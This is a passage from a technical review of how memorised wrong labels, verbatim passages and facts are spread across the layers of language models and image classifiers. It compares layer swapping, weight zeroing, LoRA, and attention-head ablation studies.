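| Pythia-160m | Like OPT, but attention and feed-forward parts run in parallel, and word order enters through attention | The Pile, 300 billion tokens | 143,000 |

The Pile is an open collection of academic papers, web pages, books, code and other text. GPT-Neo and Pythia were trained on about the same amount of it, so any difference between them probably comes from their design or training procedure.

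No family has a single decisive layer. Ranking the datasets by their centres of gravity also gives a similar order in each family. Using centres of gravity from layer retraining, Dankers and Titov found a mean rank correlation of 0.85 across the six pairs of families. BERT's ranking is similar to the others even though it was pretrained on less than 2% as much text as OPT, and to fill in missing words rather than predict the next one. The order of the datasets therefore seems to depend little on how a model was pretrained. It could still depend on the fine-tuning procedure, which was nearly the same for all four families.

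The families differ more in how evenly the layers matter. For some datasets, the layer scores from swapping are nearly equal across all 12 layers in BERT and OPT, whereas in GPT-Neo and Pythia they decline more clearly from bottom to top. Dankers concludes in the thesis that memorisation is more distributed in BERT and OPT. However, counts of how many layers must change are available only for OPT, so we don't know whether changing fewer layers would be enough in Pythia.

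Layer design doesn't explain this grouping well, because OPT and GPT-Neo have nearly the same design but are in different groups. The two families with less even scores are the two that were trained only on the Pile, but with so few models, this may be a coincidence.

### Pythia as the exception

Pythia relies on early layers more than the other families do. It has the lowest centres of gravity, and the probes that distinguish noisy from clean examples reach their best scores in earlier layers. Its results also correlate least with those of the other families. The table gives the rank correlation for each pair of families, with the results of all four tests pooled.

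| Pair | Centres of gravity | Scores of individual layers |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and OPT | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| BERT and GPT-Neo | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| OPT and GPT-Neo | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Pythia and BERT | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Pythia and OPT | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Pythia and GPT-Neo | 0.48 | 0.65 |

Much of Pythia's disagreement on the centres of gravity probably comes from the less reliable tests. The pooled figures include forgetting gradients, which did barely better than guessing at finding the right layers of Pythia in the control experiment. For retraining alone, the mean correlation over the six pairs is 0.85, so the correlations add up to 5.1. The three pairs without Pythia can contribute at most 3, so the three pairs with Pythia must average at least 0.70, compared with 0.49 in the table.

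Pythia's correlations with the other families are also higher for the scores of individual layers, and are close to those between the other pairs of families. This is partly because scores decline from early to late layers in every family, which raises the correlation even if two families rank the datasets differently. Pythia therefore differs from the other families much more in how strongly it leans towards early layers than in which datasets show that lean most.

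To look for a cause, Dankers used canonical correlation analysis to compare each layer's hidden states before fine-tuning with those of the noisy-label model afterwards. This method finds weighted sums of the numbers in one set of hidden states that correlate most strongly with weighted sums of those in the other. A similarity near 1 means the two sets carry nearly the same information up to a linear transformation, while a lower value means fine-tuning changed the hidden states more.

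Pythia showed by far the largest changes in the earliest layers. The input embeddings were frozen, so these changes must have started in the early layers themselves. They may help explain why Pythia's memorised labels depend unusually strongly on those layers.

However, the noisy-label models had learned both the task and the wrong labels, and memorising the wrong labels may have caused the large changes in Pythia's early layers. Repeating the comparison with the original-label models would help to separate the two effects. If Pythia's early layers changed just as much without any wrong labels to memorise, the cause would have to be something about how Pythia learns in general.

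Dankers suggests that Pythia's parallel layout may be the cause. During training, the gradient travels from the top of the model to the bottom and can shrink on the way (the vanishing gradient problem). The longest route through 12 layers passes through 24 normalisation steps when the two parts of each layer run one after the other, but only 12 when they run in parallel. Pythia's early layers might therefore receive a stronger training signal and change more.

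This explanation is untested and open to doubt. OPT and GPT-Neo also have a direct additive route through every layer that bypasses the normalisation steps, so their early layers may not lack a training signal. Pythia also differs from them in other ways, including how it represents word order. A good test would be to fine-tune two models that differ only in whether the parts of each layer run in parallel.

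Pythia's early layers may also matter for other kinds of memory. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that Pythia-1B learns memorised pretraining text largely in its lower layers.

### A model with 24 layers

OPT-1.3B has the same basic design and pretraining data as OPT-125m, but has 24 layers, hidden states of 2,048 numbers and about 1.2 billion parameters outside the embeddings. Dankers and Titov fine-tuned one noisy-label model and one original-label model for each of the twelve datasets, then repeated layer swapping and the centroid analysis. They did not repeat layer retraining. A 24-layer model has 300 possible windows instead of 78, and each would have needed its own training run.

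Memorisation was again gradual. In the three datasets with complete grids available, swapping a single layer removed almost none of the wrong labels, and swapping longer windows of layers removed a larger share. The order of the datasets by centre of gravity was also similar across models. The rank correlation with OPT-1.3B was 0.87 for OPT-125m, 0.84 for GPT-Neo, 0.75 for BERT and 0.73 for Pythia, all of which are smaller models. As before, memorisation depended on lower layers for the language-understanding tasks than for most of the other tasks.

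The crossings, where noisy examples move closer to their wrong class than to their original one, correlated even more strongly, at 0.94, with those of the smaller models. The layers at which the two classes first separate had a correlation of only 0.15, which is not statistically significant. The datasets therefore crossed in a similar order in the larger and smaller models, even though their classes separated in a different order. This suggests that the crossing reflects more than how early a model can tell the classes apart.

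The most important layers differed between the two OPT models, though. In OPT-125m, short windows at the bottom of the model were among the most effective for both RTE and SST-2. In OPT-1.3B, short windows in the middle worked best, and the lowest layers mattered much less. The upper layers mattered more for SST-2 and TREC than for RTE and WiC.

The original paper and the later thesis describe this result differently. In the paper, Dankers and Titov write that the middle layers of OPT-1.3B matter more than the late ones. In the thesis, Dankers writes that the earlier layers are still more important, but that "early" might be relative to model size and the effects of fine-tuning. Both descriptions count against the generalisation-first hypothesis, since neither gives the last layers a special role. But only the second suggests a way to predict where the important layers will be in a larger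 model, which would help someone who wants to remove a memory from it.

### Is "early" relative to where fine-tuning acts?

The canonical correlation analysis provides some support for the relative reading. Fine-tuning changed the hidden states of OPT-1.3B less than those of OPT-125m throughout the model. To compare where the changes occurred, Dankers rescaled the similarities of both models to the same range and expressed each layer's position as a percentage of the model's depth. On this scale, fine-tuning affected the early layers of the larger model less than those of the smaller one.

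Suppose fine-tuning changes every layer of a 12-layer model but only layers 9 to 24 of a 24-layer model. If memorisation depends most on the first third of the changed layers, those are layers 1 to 4 in the small model and roughly layers 9 to 13 in the large one. Memorisation would then appear to be in the early layers of the small model and the middle layers of the large one, even though the same rule holds in both.

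Some connection between fine-tuning changes and memorisation follows from how swapping works. Let $P_\ell$ be the pretrained weights of layer $\ell$, and let $\Delta^{N}_\ell$ and $\Delta^{O}_\ell$ be the changes that fine-tuning makes to them in the noisy-label and original-label models. The two versions of the layer then differ by

$$(P_\ell + \Delta^{N}_\ell) - (P_\ell + \Delta^{O}_\ell) = \Delta^{N}_\ell - \Delta^{O}_\ell.$$

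If fine-tuning doesn't change a layer in either model, the layer is identical in both, so swapping it cannot remove any wrong labels. A layer that fine-tuning hardly changes will therefore tend to look unimportant. A layer that changes a great deal won't necessarily look important, because the changes may come from learning the ordinary task and be nearly the same in both models.

The relative reading would be more convincing if it predicted which of the changed layers matter most. The evidence for it comes from Pythia, where the early layers change and matter most, and OPT-1.3B, where they change less and matter less. It was proposed after both results were known, and no one has tested it on another model.

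The two OPT experiments differed in training settings as well as model size. The small models trained with a learning rate of 0.00001 and mostly in batches of 8 examples, while OPT-1.3B used half that learning rate and batches of 16 or 32. Larger batches mean fewer updates per pass through the same data. These differences could partly explain why fine-tuning changed OPT-1.3B less overall, but they don't obviously explain why its early layers changed less in relative terms. OPT-1.3B is also deeper and wider than OPT-125m, so the experiments can't separate the effect of depth from that of width.

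Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, give a better idea of where fine-tuning acts in larger models. They compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of four OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the largest, which has 64 layers, the similarity between the two versions' hidden states stayed above 0.98 until layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. When they fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model on another dataset, the attention weights in the last layer changed about twice as much as those in the early layers.

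If memories depend on the first layers that fine-tuning changes substantially, memories of wrong labels in models like these might depend on layers near the top. An experimenter could then mistake this for evidence of the generalisation-first hypothesis. But Zhao and colleagues did not train on wrong labels, so their results cannot confirm that such memories depend on those layers.

Their other experiments suggest that how much a layer changes in fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much it matters. They trained small add-on weights in one fifth of the layers at a time and tested the models on school mathematics problems. Training a single fifth near the middle of the 7-billion-parameter model gave 37.5% accuracy, compared with 28% for training all the layers. Training only the top fifth of the smallest model gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers. The layers that change most when all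 layers are trained are not the ones where training helps most. For memorised labels too, we would need to change the layers and count the lost labels, rather than only measure how far fine-tuning moved each layer.

### Larger models and other kinds of fine-tuning

The models in the Edinburgh experiments are all small and all answer through a new classification head. Developers now more often fine-tune a model to write its answer as text, using the output layer it already has from pretraining. They usually add an instruction to each example and train on many tasks at once.

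Dankers expects the main finding about the lower layers to carry over to this kind of fine-tuning, because the two procedures are otherwise similar, but also expects training on many tasks to affect where each task's memories are stored. These predictions are untested. The output head might make a difference, because a classification head starts with random weights, whereas a pretrained output head can already produce words such as "positive" and "negative". The layers may therefore have to change in different ways to produce the same wrong answer.

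As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a comparable test on larger models, on models that write their answers as text after ordinary pretraining, or on models fine-tuned with low-rank adapters. Several studies cover part of the question.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* comes closest in its choice of models, which were GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B. All three wrote their answers as text, and 20%, 30% or 40% of the training answers were replaced with wrong ones. The noise usually changed the hidden states most in the later layers, but it changed the attention patterns mostly in the early layers of GPT-2 and Qwen2 and in the early to middle layers of Llama-2. The changes in attention were small, but they show that noise can affect early layers even when the hidden states there remain similar. These comparisons used test examples, so they don't show where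 the training answers were memorised.

Qwen2 and Llama-2 also learned through low-rank adapters, a common way to fine-tune large models cheaply. The method, known as LoRA, freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W$ and trains only a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

$W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where $r$ is a small number called the rank. Training adjusts $r(d + k)$ numbers instead of $dk$. If $W$ is a square matrix with 768 rows and $r$ is 8, training adjusts 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824, or about 2% as many.

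Because LoRA trains so few parameters, a model might memorise less, or memorise in different layers. Research so far has mostly examined whether it memorises less. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, found that LoRA considerably reduces the risk that a model reproduces its fine-tuning data, and that model size does not have its usual effect on memorisation. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that LoRA learns the clean patterns first and memorises wrong labels later, with the timing dependent on the rank and the share of wrong labels.

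The advantage does not appear in every comparison. When 40% of the sentiment labels were wrong, GPT-2 reached a test accuracy of 75.5% with full fine-tuning and 73.9% with LoRA, according to *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*. But test accuracy is only an indirect measure of how many wrong labels a model has memorised.

*Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) examines where adapters store what they memorise by comparing types of weight matrix rather than layers. In attention, the query and key matrices determine which tokens are read, and the value and output matrices determine what information is passed on. At the same rank and number of parameters, adapting the value and output matrices contributed more to memorisation than adapting the query and key matrices. Memorisation also increased with rank, but by less at higher ranks.

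*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) compares layers in a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Here the rewards did not depend on correct answers, but the training still improved the model's scores on some mathematics benchmarks by activating answers it had already memorised. The study traced this effect to layers 18 to 20 and layers 21 to 22. On one benchmark, accuracy was 42% when only the first group was kept in its trained version, 32% with only the second, and 46% with both. The model had scored 50% before this training, so even the two groups together did not reproduce the improvement. The finding fits the idea that several layers cooperate, but it concerns how a model retrieves answers memorised earlier, not where it stores new wrong labels.

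The best evidence on wrong answers in models that write text still comes from the small arithmetic model in *Reason to Rote*, where the higher layers mattered most. Du and colleagues replaced the feed-forward activations in its lower layers with those from another, randomly chosen sum, which only mildly damaged the memorised answers. The relative reading of "early" doesn't easily explain this result, because the model had no pretraining, so training had to shape every layer. The link between good generalisation and deeper memorisation explains it better, since the model solved nearly all new sums. But the experiment differs from the Edinburgh ones in too many ways to isolate the effect of writing answers as text.

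Adapters would make the missing experiment fairly easy to run. Removing the correction $BA$ from a window of layers restores those layers' exact pretrained weights, and replacing it with the correction from an original-label model is equivalent to layer swapping. An experimenter could fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on the same twelve datasets, have it write the labels as words, and count how many wrong labels it still produces after each change.

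## Do memorised passages and facts show the same spread over layers?

Most research on memorisation in language models concerns passages a model repeats word for word or facts it recalls, not wrong labels. Studies of passages also find that many layers take part, but they disagree about whether early or late layers matter most. In one study, disabling a single attention head was enough to remove most of the memorised passages tested.

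### How a passage or a fact differs from a wrong label

A wrong label is one choice among a few classes, whereas a passage is a long series of choices among tens of thousands of possible tokens. The wrong label also contradicts the general pattern, while general knowledge of language usually helps to predict a passage. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, point out that the texts language models memorise are neither noisy nor unusual. In their experiments, a model that had never seen the passages still predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens correctly.

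The training conditions differ too. The Edinburgh models trained on every noisy example 50 times in a short fine-tuning run. A model instead learns passages during pretraining, when they are scattered among billions of other tokens and later training may overwrite them.

A model can recall a fact as a short answer to many differently worded prompts. As *SoK* notes, a model that memorises a sentence stating a fact has also memorised the fact, though only in a low-level form. But a model can know where the Eiffel Tower is without being able to repeat any particular sentence about it.

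Passages are also harder to test. When layer swapping removes a wrong label, the original label should come back, which shows that the model still works. A passage has no original version to return to, and the usual test counts it as lost as soon as one token differs. If a change to the model left each of 32 tokens with a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the model would reproduce the whole passage only

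$$0.95^{32} \approx 19\%$$

of the time. Slight damage to a model can therefore look like the removal of a memory, so experimenters also have to check how well the model predicts other text.

### Following a passage through training

The most detailed study of where passages are learned is *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, which Florian Eichin and colleagues published in September 2026. They examined Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, focusing on Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers.

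They count a sequence as memorised if it is *32-extractable*, meaning that the model, given the first 32 tokens, produces exactly the next 32 when it always picks the most probable token. They exclude code and repetitive text, because a model can often continue those without having memorised them.

The remaining sequences fall into two groups from the taxonomy in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024). A model *recites* text it has seen often and *recollects* text it has seen rarely. (It *reconstructs* predictable templates, which the filter was meant to exclude.) Eichin and colleagues separated the two groups at five occurrences in the training data. They studied 32 recited sequences, 32 recollected sequences, and 64 control sequences that occurred about as often but were not extractable.

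Both definitions are somewhat fragile. Eichin and colleagues took the memorised sequences from an existing list. When they reran the test, 10% to 20% of the sequences were not extractable, although only a few tokens differed. They suspect that small numerical differences between computers caused this. Counting exact copies can also underestimate how often a text appeared in a model's training data. Huang and colleagues inspected rare sequences that Pythia-6.9B had apparently memorised and found that 54% followed a template and 21% were variants of other texts. The rest continued a pattern, such as a series of numbers, or combined common phrases.

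To find out where the learning happened, Eichin and colleagues split up the change in a sequence's loss at each training step. Every text in the training batch contributes to the update of the weights, and so does weight decay, which steadily shrinks them. The effect of one such contribution on the loss of sequence $x$ is

$$\mathcal{I}(x) = -\,\lVert \Phi(x) \rVert \cdot \lVert u \rVert \cdot \cos(\Phi(x), u).$$

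Here $\Phi(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on $x$, averaged over the path from the old weights to the new ones, and $u$ is the contribution, which training subtracts from the weights. The formula has three factors:

- *Sensitivity*, $\lVert \Phi(x) \rVert$, is how strongly the loss on $x$ reacts to changes in the weights.
- *Update size*, $\lVert u \rVert$, is how far the contribution moves the weights.
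- *Alignment*, $\cos(\Phi(x), u)$, is how well the direction of the movement suits $x$, from −1 to 1.

With a sensitivity of 2, an update size of 0.1 and an alignment of 0.3, the loss falls by 0.06, and the model has learned the sequence a little better. If the alignment is −0.3 instead, the loss rises by 0.06, and the model has begun to forget the sequence. If the alignment is 0, even a large update doesn't change the loss.

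$\Phi(x)$ and $u$ have one entry per weight, so the total splits into a sum over layers. This breakdown gives more information than the forgetting gradients in the Edinburgh experiments, which measure only sensitivity, and only at one moment in training.

The formula is exact for a complete training record, but Pythia's developers did not release the optimiser's internal state. Eichin and colleagues therefore estimated part of that state and left out momentum, the part of each update that carries over from earlier steps. They also simulated one update at each of 33 saved checkpoints, with the studied sequences added to the batch. The results show the influence a sequence would have had at those checkpoints, not the effect of its actual occurrences in training.

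### Influence is spread out but peaks in lower layers

Parts throughout the model contributed to memorisation, but the loss on memorised sequences was most sensitive to changes in the lower layers throughout training. The alignment of a sequence with its own update was also highest in those layers. Among component types, alignment was highest in the feed-forward parts, where it was about twice as high for memorised sequences as for the controls.

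For most of training, a sequence's alignment with its own update was between 0.3 and 0.4 for recited sequences, about 0.25 for recollected ones and 0.18 for controls. But updates from other texts worked against recited sequences, especially in the first four layers, and had little effect on recollected ones. Eichin and colleagues conclude that recited passages need repetition because the model keeps forgetting them. Influence peaked in the lower layers for both groups, so how often a passage occurs seems to affect how well the memory survives more than which layers hold it.

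The timing of passage memorisation also fits the generalisation-first hypothesis poorly. The model's loss on recited sequences diverged from its loss on the controls by step 256 of 143,000, and its loss on recollected sequences did so by step 1,000. By step 10,000, the model predicted more than 80% of the memorised tokens correctly, while its score on a test of basic grammar had only just reached a first plateau. In Tänzer and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, BERT began to fit wrong labels only after it had finished learning general patterns.

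### Removing passages with a few weights or one head

To check that the weights they had identified mattered, Eichin and colleagues ranked them by their influence on the 64 memorised sequences and set the most influential ones to zero. In Pythia-1B, zeroing roughly 16,000 of the 800 million weights outside the embeddings (0.002%) was enough to remove the sampled memories, and the loss on control sequences rose by less than 0.1. A ranking based on only the first 2,000 training steps also worked, but required zeroing ten times as many weights. The procedure also succeeded in the other models they tested, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters, with a different number of weights zeroed in each.

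In models with up to one billion parameters, zeroing a single attention head had almost the same effect. In Pythia-1B, this was the first head in the first layer. Without it, the model reproduced only five recited sequences and one recollected sequence. The head also matters for ordinary text, since loss on control sequences rose by about 0.25, a 28% increase in perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token). In models with 1.4 billion parameters or more, none of the heads tested had this effect, though the search covered only the three most promising attention layers of each model.

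These memories are localised in the sense that changing one layer is enough to undo them. But the head probably doesn't store the passages, since dozens of unrelated texts depended on it, which suggests that it does something they all need. Eichin and colleagues likewise describe it as a shared mechanism that forms early in training.

An experiment with much simpler models illustrates how a memory can depend on attention without being stored there. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained one-layer models on random sequences of 100 bits, then on a new set until the models had forgotten the old one. When they restored the old feed-forward weights but kept the new attention weights, the models recalled the old sequences above chance. The attention heads seemed to identify the sequence, and the feed-forward part stored how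 it continued.

If Pythia divides the work in a similar way, zeroing a head blocks access to memories stored elsewhere. This would also explain why most of the weights Eichin and colleagues had to zero were in attention, even though the feed-forward parts showed the most alignment.

The 32-token test is so strict that it may exaggerate the effect further. If the damaged model still got each token right 93% of the time, we would expect the number of extractable sequences to fall from 64 to about 6, since 0.93 to the power of 32 is about 0.1.

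By contrast, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed larger sets of heads and inferred that memorisation is spread over the attention heads. They first removed 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2-XL, chosen because the model could predict Wikipedia text without them. The number of passages it could recite fell from 5,540 to 473. Removing a different set of 558 heads, chosen with another benchmark, reduced the number to 1,133. However, the two sets must share at least 87 heads (729 + 558 − 1,200), so a few critical heads could still be responsible in this model.

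Eichin and colleagues caution that their findings concern word-for-word memorisation in one model family, and that it remains open whether they extend to noisy labels. The restriction to one family matters because *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) found that the heads most important for memorised text were in similar layers within a family, but in different layers from one family to another. The study disabled one head at a time in 20 models from six families.

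### Early layers, late layers and two kinds of passage

Earlier studies of memorised passages had reached conflicting conclusions. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) examined GPT-Neo-125M, one of the four models that Dankers and Titov later fine-tuned. They compared 442 paragraphs that the model could continue exactly for 50 tokens with 12,422 that it could not. Memorised paragraphs had relatively large gradients in the lower layers, while the others had larger gradients in the higher layers. One attention head in the second layer attended mostly to rare words, which may help the model recognise a paragraph.

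Gradients are weak evidence by themselves, as the Edinburgh control experiment showed. But Stoehr and colleagues also made the model forget paragraphs by retraining only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, while retraining a random 0.1% did not work. Those weights were spread over several layers, so the experiment doesn't show that changing the one head would have been enough. They also copied activations between an intact and an altered paragraph, and this test pointed to other components.

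Huang and colleagues used a design much like that of the Edinburgh model pairs. They trained two copies of the same Pythia-160m checkpoint, one on ordinary data and the other on the same data with some new passages inserted many times. They then transferred internal states from the copy that had memorised the passages to the one that had not.

For most layers, the receiving model could use its own weights to process the states passed to an attention or feed-forward part and still produce the next memorised token in more than half of the cases where transferring the part's output worked. The main exceptions were the feed-forward parts of the second and fourth layers and the attention parts of the second and fifth, where the figure was about 30%. Huang and colleagues infer that these parts probably store memorised information. However, no transfer at a single layer made the receiving model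 produce more than the first one or two tokens of a passage.

*Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution* (2025) provides the evidence for late layers. In six GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal bypassed the attention in one layer at a time, so that each token received information only from itself in that layer. Doing this in the last quarter of the layers greatly reduced word-for-word reproduction but barely affected scores on standard benchmarks. The effect was weaker in larger models.

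But bypassing attention in the early layers also stopped the model from reciting the passages. It reduced the benchmark scores to the level of guessing too, which is why Menta and colleagues link the early layers to general ability and the late ones to memorisation. When they bypassed all the attention in any one quarter of the model, exact reproduction fell almost to zero. Every quarter was therefore necessary for reciting passages, and the last quarter differed only in that the model could do most other things without it.

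Their mathematical analysis suggests why early changes do so much damage. Under a linear approximation, each later layer can multiply a disturbance by up to

$$(1 + \lVert W \rVert)(1 + \alpha),$$

where $\lVert W \rVert$ is the most that the layer's feed-forward part can amplify its input, and $\alpha$ is the share of attention that the last token pays to itself. With values of 0.5 and 0.2, the factor is 1.8, and a disturbance could grow up to 357 times over ten layers. This is an upper limit and not a prediction, but it means that an early layer can appear important for a memory just because so much computation follows it.

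Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) explain the conflict differently in *Guess or Recall?*, arguing that the studies mixed two kinds of passage. A model can *guess* a passage if most of the continuation follows from the beginning, as in a template, a list or repetitive code. Otherwise, it has to *recall* the passage.

To test whether this division reflects a real difference inside the model, they used attention weights, which record how strongly each token attends to each earlier one. For a 64-token text, these weights form a square grid that resembles an image. They trained small image-recognition networks to sort texts into categories using these grids, one per layer. If the networks learned a set of categories easily, the model presumably processes those categories differently.

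A comparison of 54 sets of categories on Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters found that the best set had three: guessed, recalled and not memorised. Its lowest F1 score for any category was 89.0%, compared with 64.7% for the older taxonomy of reciting, reconstructing and recollecting. Three categories are easier to learn than four, but the new set still scored well above every four-category set after a correction for chance. How often a passage occurred in the training data made little difference to the attention patterns.

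Dentan and colleagues then worked out which layers the networks relied on. In Pythia-12B, which has 36 layers, the signs of guessing were strongest in layer 6 and the signs of recall were strongest in the last layer, where tokens attended mostly to the few tokens just before them. The last-layer result fits the finding that disabling late attention suppresses recall without much harm to other abilities. The middle layers were most distinctive for text the model had not memorised. Dentan and colleagues also found that 54% of the paragraphs studied by Stoehr and colleagues were code, which would explain why lower layers stood out in that study.

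The explanation is probably incomplete. Eichin and colleagues filtered out code and repetitive text, yet influence still peaked in the lower layers. Huang and colleagues included some passages with their tokens in random order, so little of them could be guessed, and the lower layers differed most for these passages too.

The method of Dentan and colleagues also has the same weakness as a probe. It shows where attention differs between guessed and recalled passages, but they did not disable any layers to see which passages the model could no longer recall. Nor did they examine the feed-forward parts, where Eichin and colleagues found the most alignment.

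### Recalled facts

Studies of facts disagree in a similar way. Meng and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, which corrupts the subject of a sentence, such as "the Eiffel Tower", and then restores the original hidden states in one place at a time to see which bring back the right answer. Their results pointed to early and middle layers. Dai and colleagues (2022) searched BERT for "knowledge neurons", single feed-forward units that help to express a fact, and found them mostly in the top layers. Geva and colleagues (2023) blocked parts of models during recall and found, like Meng and colleagues, that lower layers matter.

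More recently, researchers have treated these results as parts of one process. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, describes two steps identified in the blocking experiments. Feed-forward parts in early layers first add related information to the hidden state of the subject, and attention in the upper layers then extracts the requested attribute. The survey also reviews work by Yao and colleagues (2024), who removed connections between components and found circuits of attention heads and feed-forward parts that express a fact together.

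A recalled fact therefore doesn't have one location either, and an experiment may identify early or late layers as important depending on which step of recall it disturbs. Whether a fact should be edited at any of these locations is a separate question.

### Which disagreements come from the test?

The table compares the studies by type of memory. "Lower" and "upper" are relative to the depth of each model.

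| Memory | Study | Test | Models | Layers implicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Dankers and Titov | Swapping or retraining layers | Four 12-layer families, OPT-1.3B | Many; mostly lower, but middle in OPT-1.3B |
| Recited or recollected passage | Eichin and colleagues | Influence during training, zeroing weights | Pythia, 160M to 6.9B | Many, with a peak in lower layers |
| Passage, often code | Stoehr and colleagues | Gradients, retraining 0.1% of weights | GPT-Neo-125M | Many, with more weight on lower layers |
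| Inserted passage | Huang and colleagues | Transferring states between two models | Pythia-160m | Second, fourth and fifth differ most |
| Passage | Menta and colleagues | Bypassing attention | GPT-Neo and Pythia, 1.3B to 12B | All quarters necessary; only the last can go without much harm |
| Guessed passage | Dentan and colleagues | Classifying attention patterns | Pythia-12B | Lower, peak at layer 6 of 36 |
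| Recalled passage | Dentan and colleagues | Classifying attention patterns | Pythia-12B | Upper, peak at the last layer |
| Fact | Meng and colleagues | Causal tracing | GPT models | Early and middle |
| Fact | Dai and colleagues | Knowledge neurons | BERT | Top |
| Fact | Geva and colleagues | Blocking components | GPT-style models | Lower feed-forward parts, upper attention |

Studies disagree about whether memorised passages are stored in early or late layers largely because they used different tests. Menta and colleagues looked for layers that a model doesn't need for other tasks, while the studies that favour early layers looked for those where training had left the clearest trace of a passage. Both findings can be true of the same model. The disagreement over facts is similar, but may also be partly due to one study using BERT and the others using GPT models.

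The difference between guessed and recalled passages is the most likely to reflect a real difference between memories, because Dentan and colleagues found it using one test on the same models. Recited and recollected passages also differed under a single test, but they differed in how easily later training erodes them, not in where their influence peaks.

No one has applied the same test to memorised passages and wrong labels, so it is unclear how much the two have in common. The biggest apparent contrast is that zeroing one head removed about nine in ten passages from Pythia-1B, whereas swapping a whole layer usually left more than 85% of the wrong labels in place. But swapping substitutes another working layer, while zeroing removes the head's output and can disrupt all the layers above. The strict 32-token test also makes passages easier to lose than labels.

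The transfers by Huang and colleagues are closer to layer swapping, since both of their models worked normally. Their results look more like those for wrong labels, because no single layer was enough to carry over a passage. However, their transfers tested whether a layer is sufficient, whereas the Edinburgh swaps tested whether it is necessary.

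## Can changing a few neurons or weights remove what changing a few layers cannot?

Changing a few well-chosen neurons or weights can stop a network from giving a memorised answer, even when the answer depends on many layers. Researchers showed this first in image classifiers trained with wrong labels and later in language models that repeat memorised text. It is much less clear whether such changes erase the memory, because some may only keep it from reaching the output.

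### Many layers, few neurons

In one version of the four-layer toy model, each layer lowers the score of the job sentence by 2, from +3 at the start to −5 at the end. Suppose that each layer has 100 neurons, and that one neuron per layer produces the whole push and stays inactive for every other sentence. If an experimenter removes the push from $k$ layers, the final score is

$$3 - 2(4 - k) = 2k - 5,$$

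which is above zero only when $k$ is at least 3. Someone who replaces whole layers must therefore change three quarters of the model, while someone who switches off single neurons needs only three of the 400.

Suppose instead that all 100 neurons in a layer share its push equally, so that each contributes −0.02. An experimenter who replaces whole layers must still replace three, but one who switches off individual neurons must switch off at least 251. Tests that change whole layers give the same result in both cases. OPT-125m could therefore store its wrong labels in very few neurons, even though it loses nearly all of them only after seven to ten layers change.

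### Wrong labels in image classifiers

*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* provides the best evidence that networks store memorised wrong labels in small, scattered parts. Maini and colleagues trained image classifiers on data in which 10% of the labels were wrong. They used two convolutional networks, ResNet-9 and ResNet-50, and a small vision transformer, which applies the transformer design to patches of an image.

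The researchers first studied whole layers. During training, the mislabelled tenth of the images contributed about as much to the gradients as all the other images together, and mostly pulled the weights in the opposite direction. This pattern was similar across layers. The researchers then took a fully trained network and rewound one layer at a time to its weights from an earlier point in training. The networks had learned fewer than 20% of the wrong labels before the 30th pass through the data, but rewinding a single layer to before that point usually left the memorised labels intact. The last layers were not critical. The critical layers differed between the three network designs and were mostly the same ones needed for the clean images. Retraining individual layers also usually left nearly all the wrong labels in place.

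They then looked for the smallest changes that would remove a single label from a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10. At each step, they zeroed the unit whose removal would most increase the loss on the chosen image while keeping the loss on other images low. They stopped when the prediction changed. In a convolutional layer, a unit was a whole channel, which records where one visual pattern occurs in the image.

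Changing the prediction required removing an average of 5.1 units for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a clean one. Fewer than ten units were enough for more than 90% of the mislabelled images. The units were spread across several layers, with a similar distribution for both kinds of image. Accuracy on the other training images was about 10% higher after removing the units for a mislabelled image than after removing those for a clean one.

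The smaller number may reflect the network being less sure of wrong labels, so that a smaller disturbance changes them, rather than wrong labels occupying fewer units. In the toy model, a final score of −1 takes a smaller change to reverse than a score of −5, however many neurons produced either score. The experiment also removed only one label at a time. About 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images had wrong labels, and five separate units for each would make 25,000. A ResNet-9 has only a few thousand channels, so many images must share them. Zeroing every channel that matters for some wrong label would probably ruin the network.

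### Reserving neurons for memories

Maini and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding before training where the memories should go. Ordinary dropout switches off random neurons during training so that a network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. In their version, *example-tied dropout*, a fixed share of the neurons in each layer is always active. Every training image also receives a small random selection of the remaining neurons, which are active only when the network trains on that image. Neuron $j$ is therefore active for image $i$ if

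$$j \in G \cup M_i,$$

where $G$ is the set of general neurons and $M_i$ the set reserved for that image. After training, the researchers switch off all the neurons outside $G$. The method doesn't require knowing which labels are wrong, because every image gets reserved neurons.

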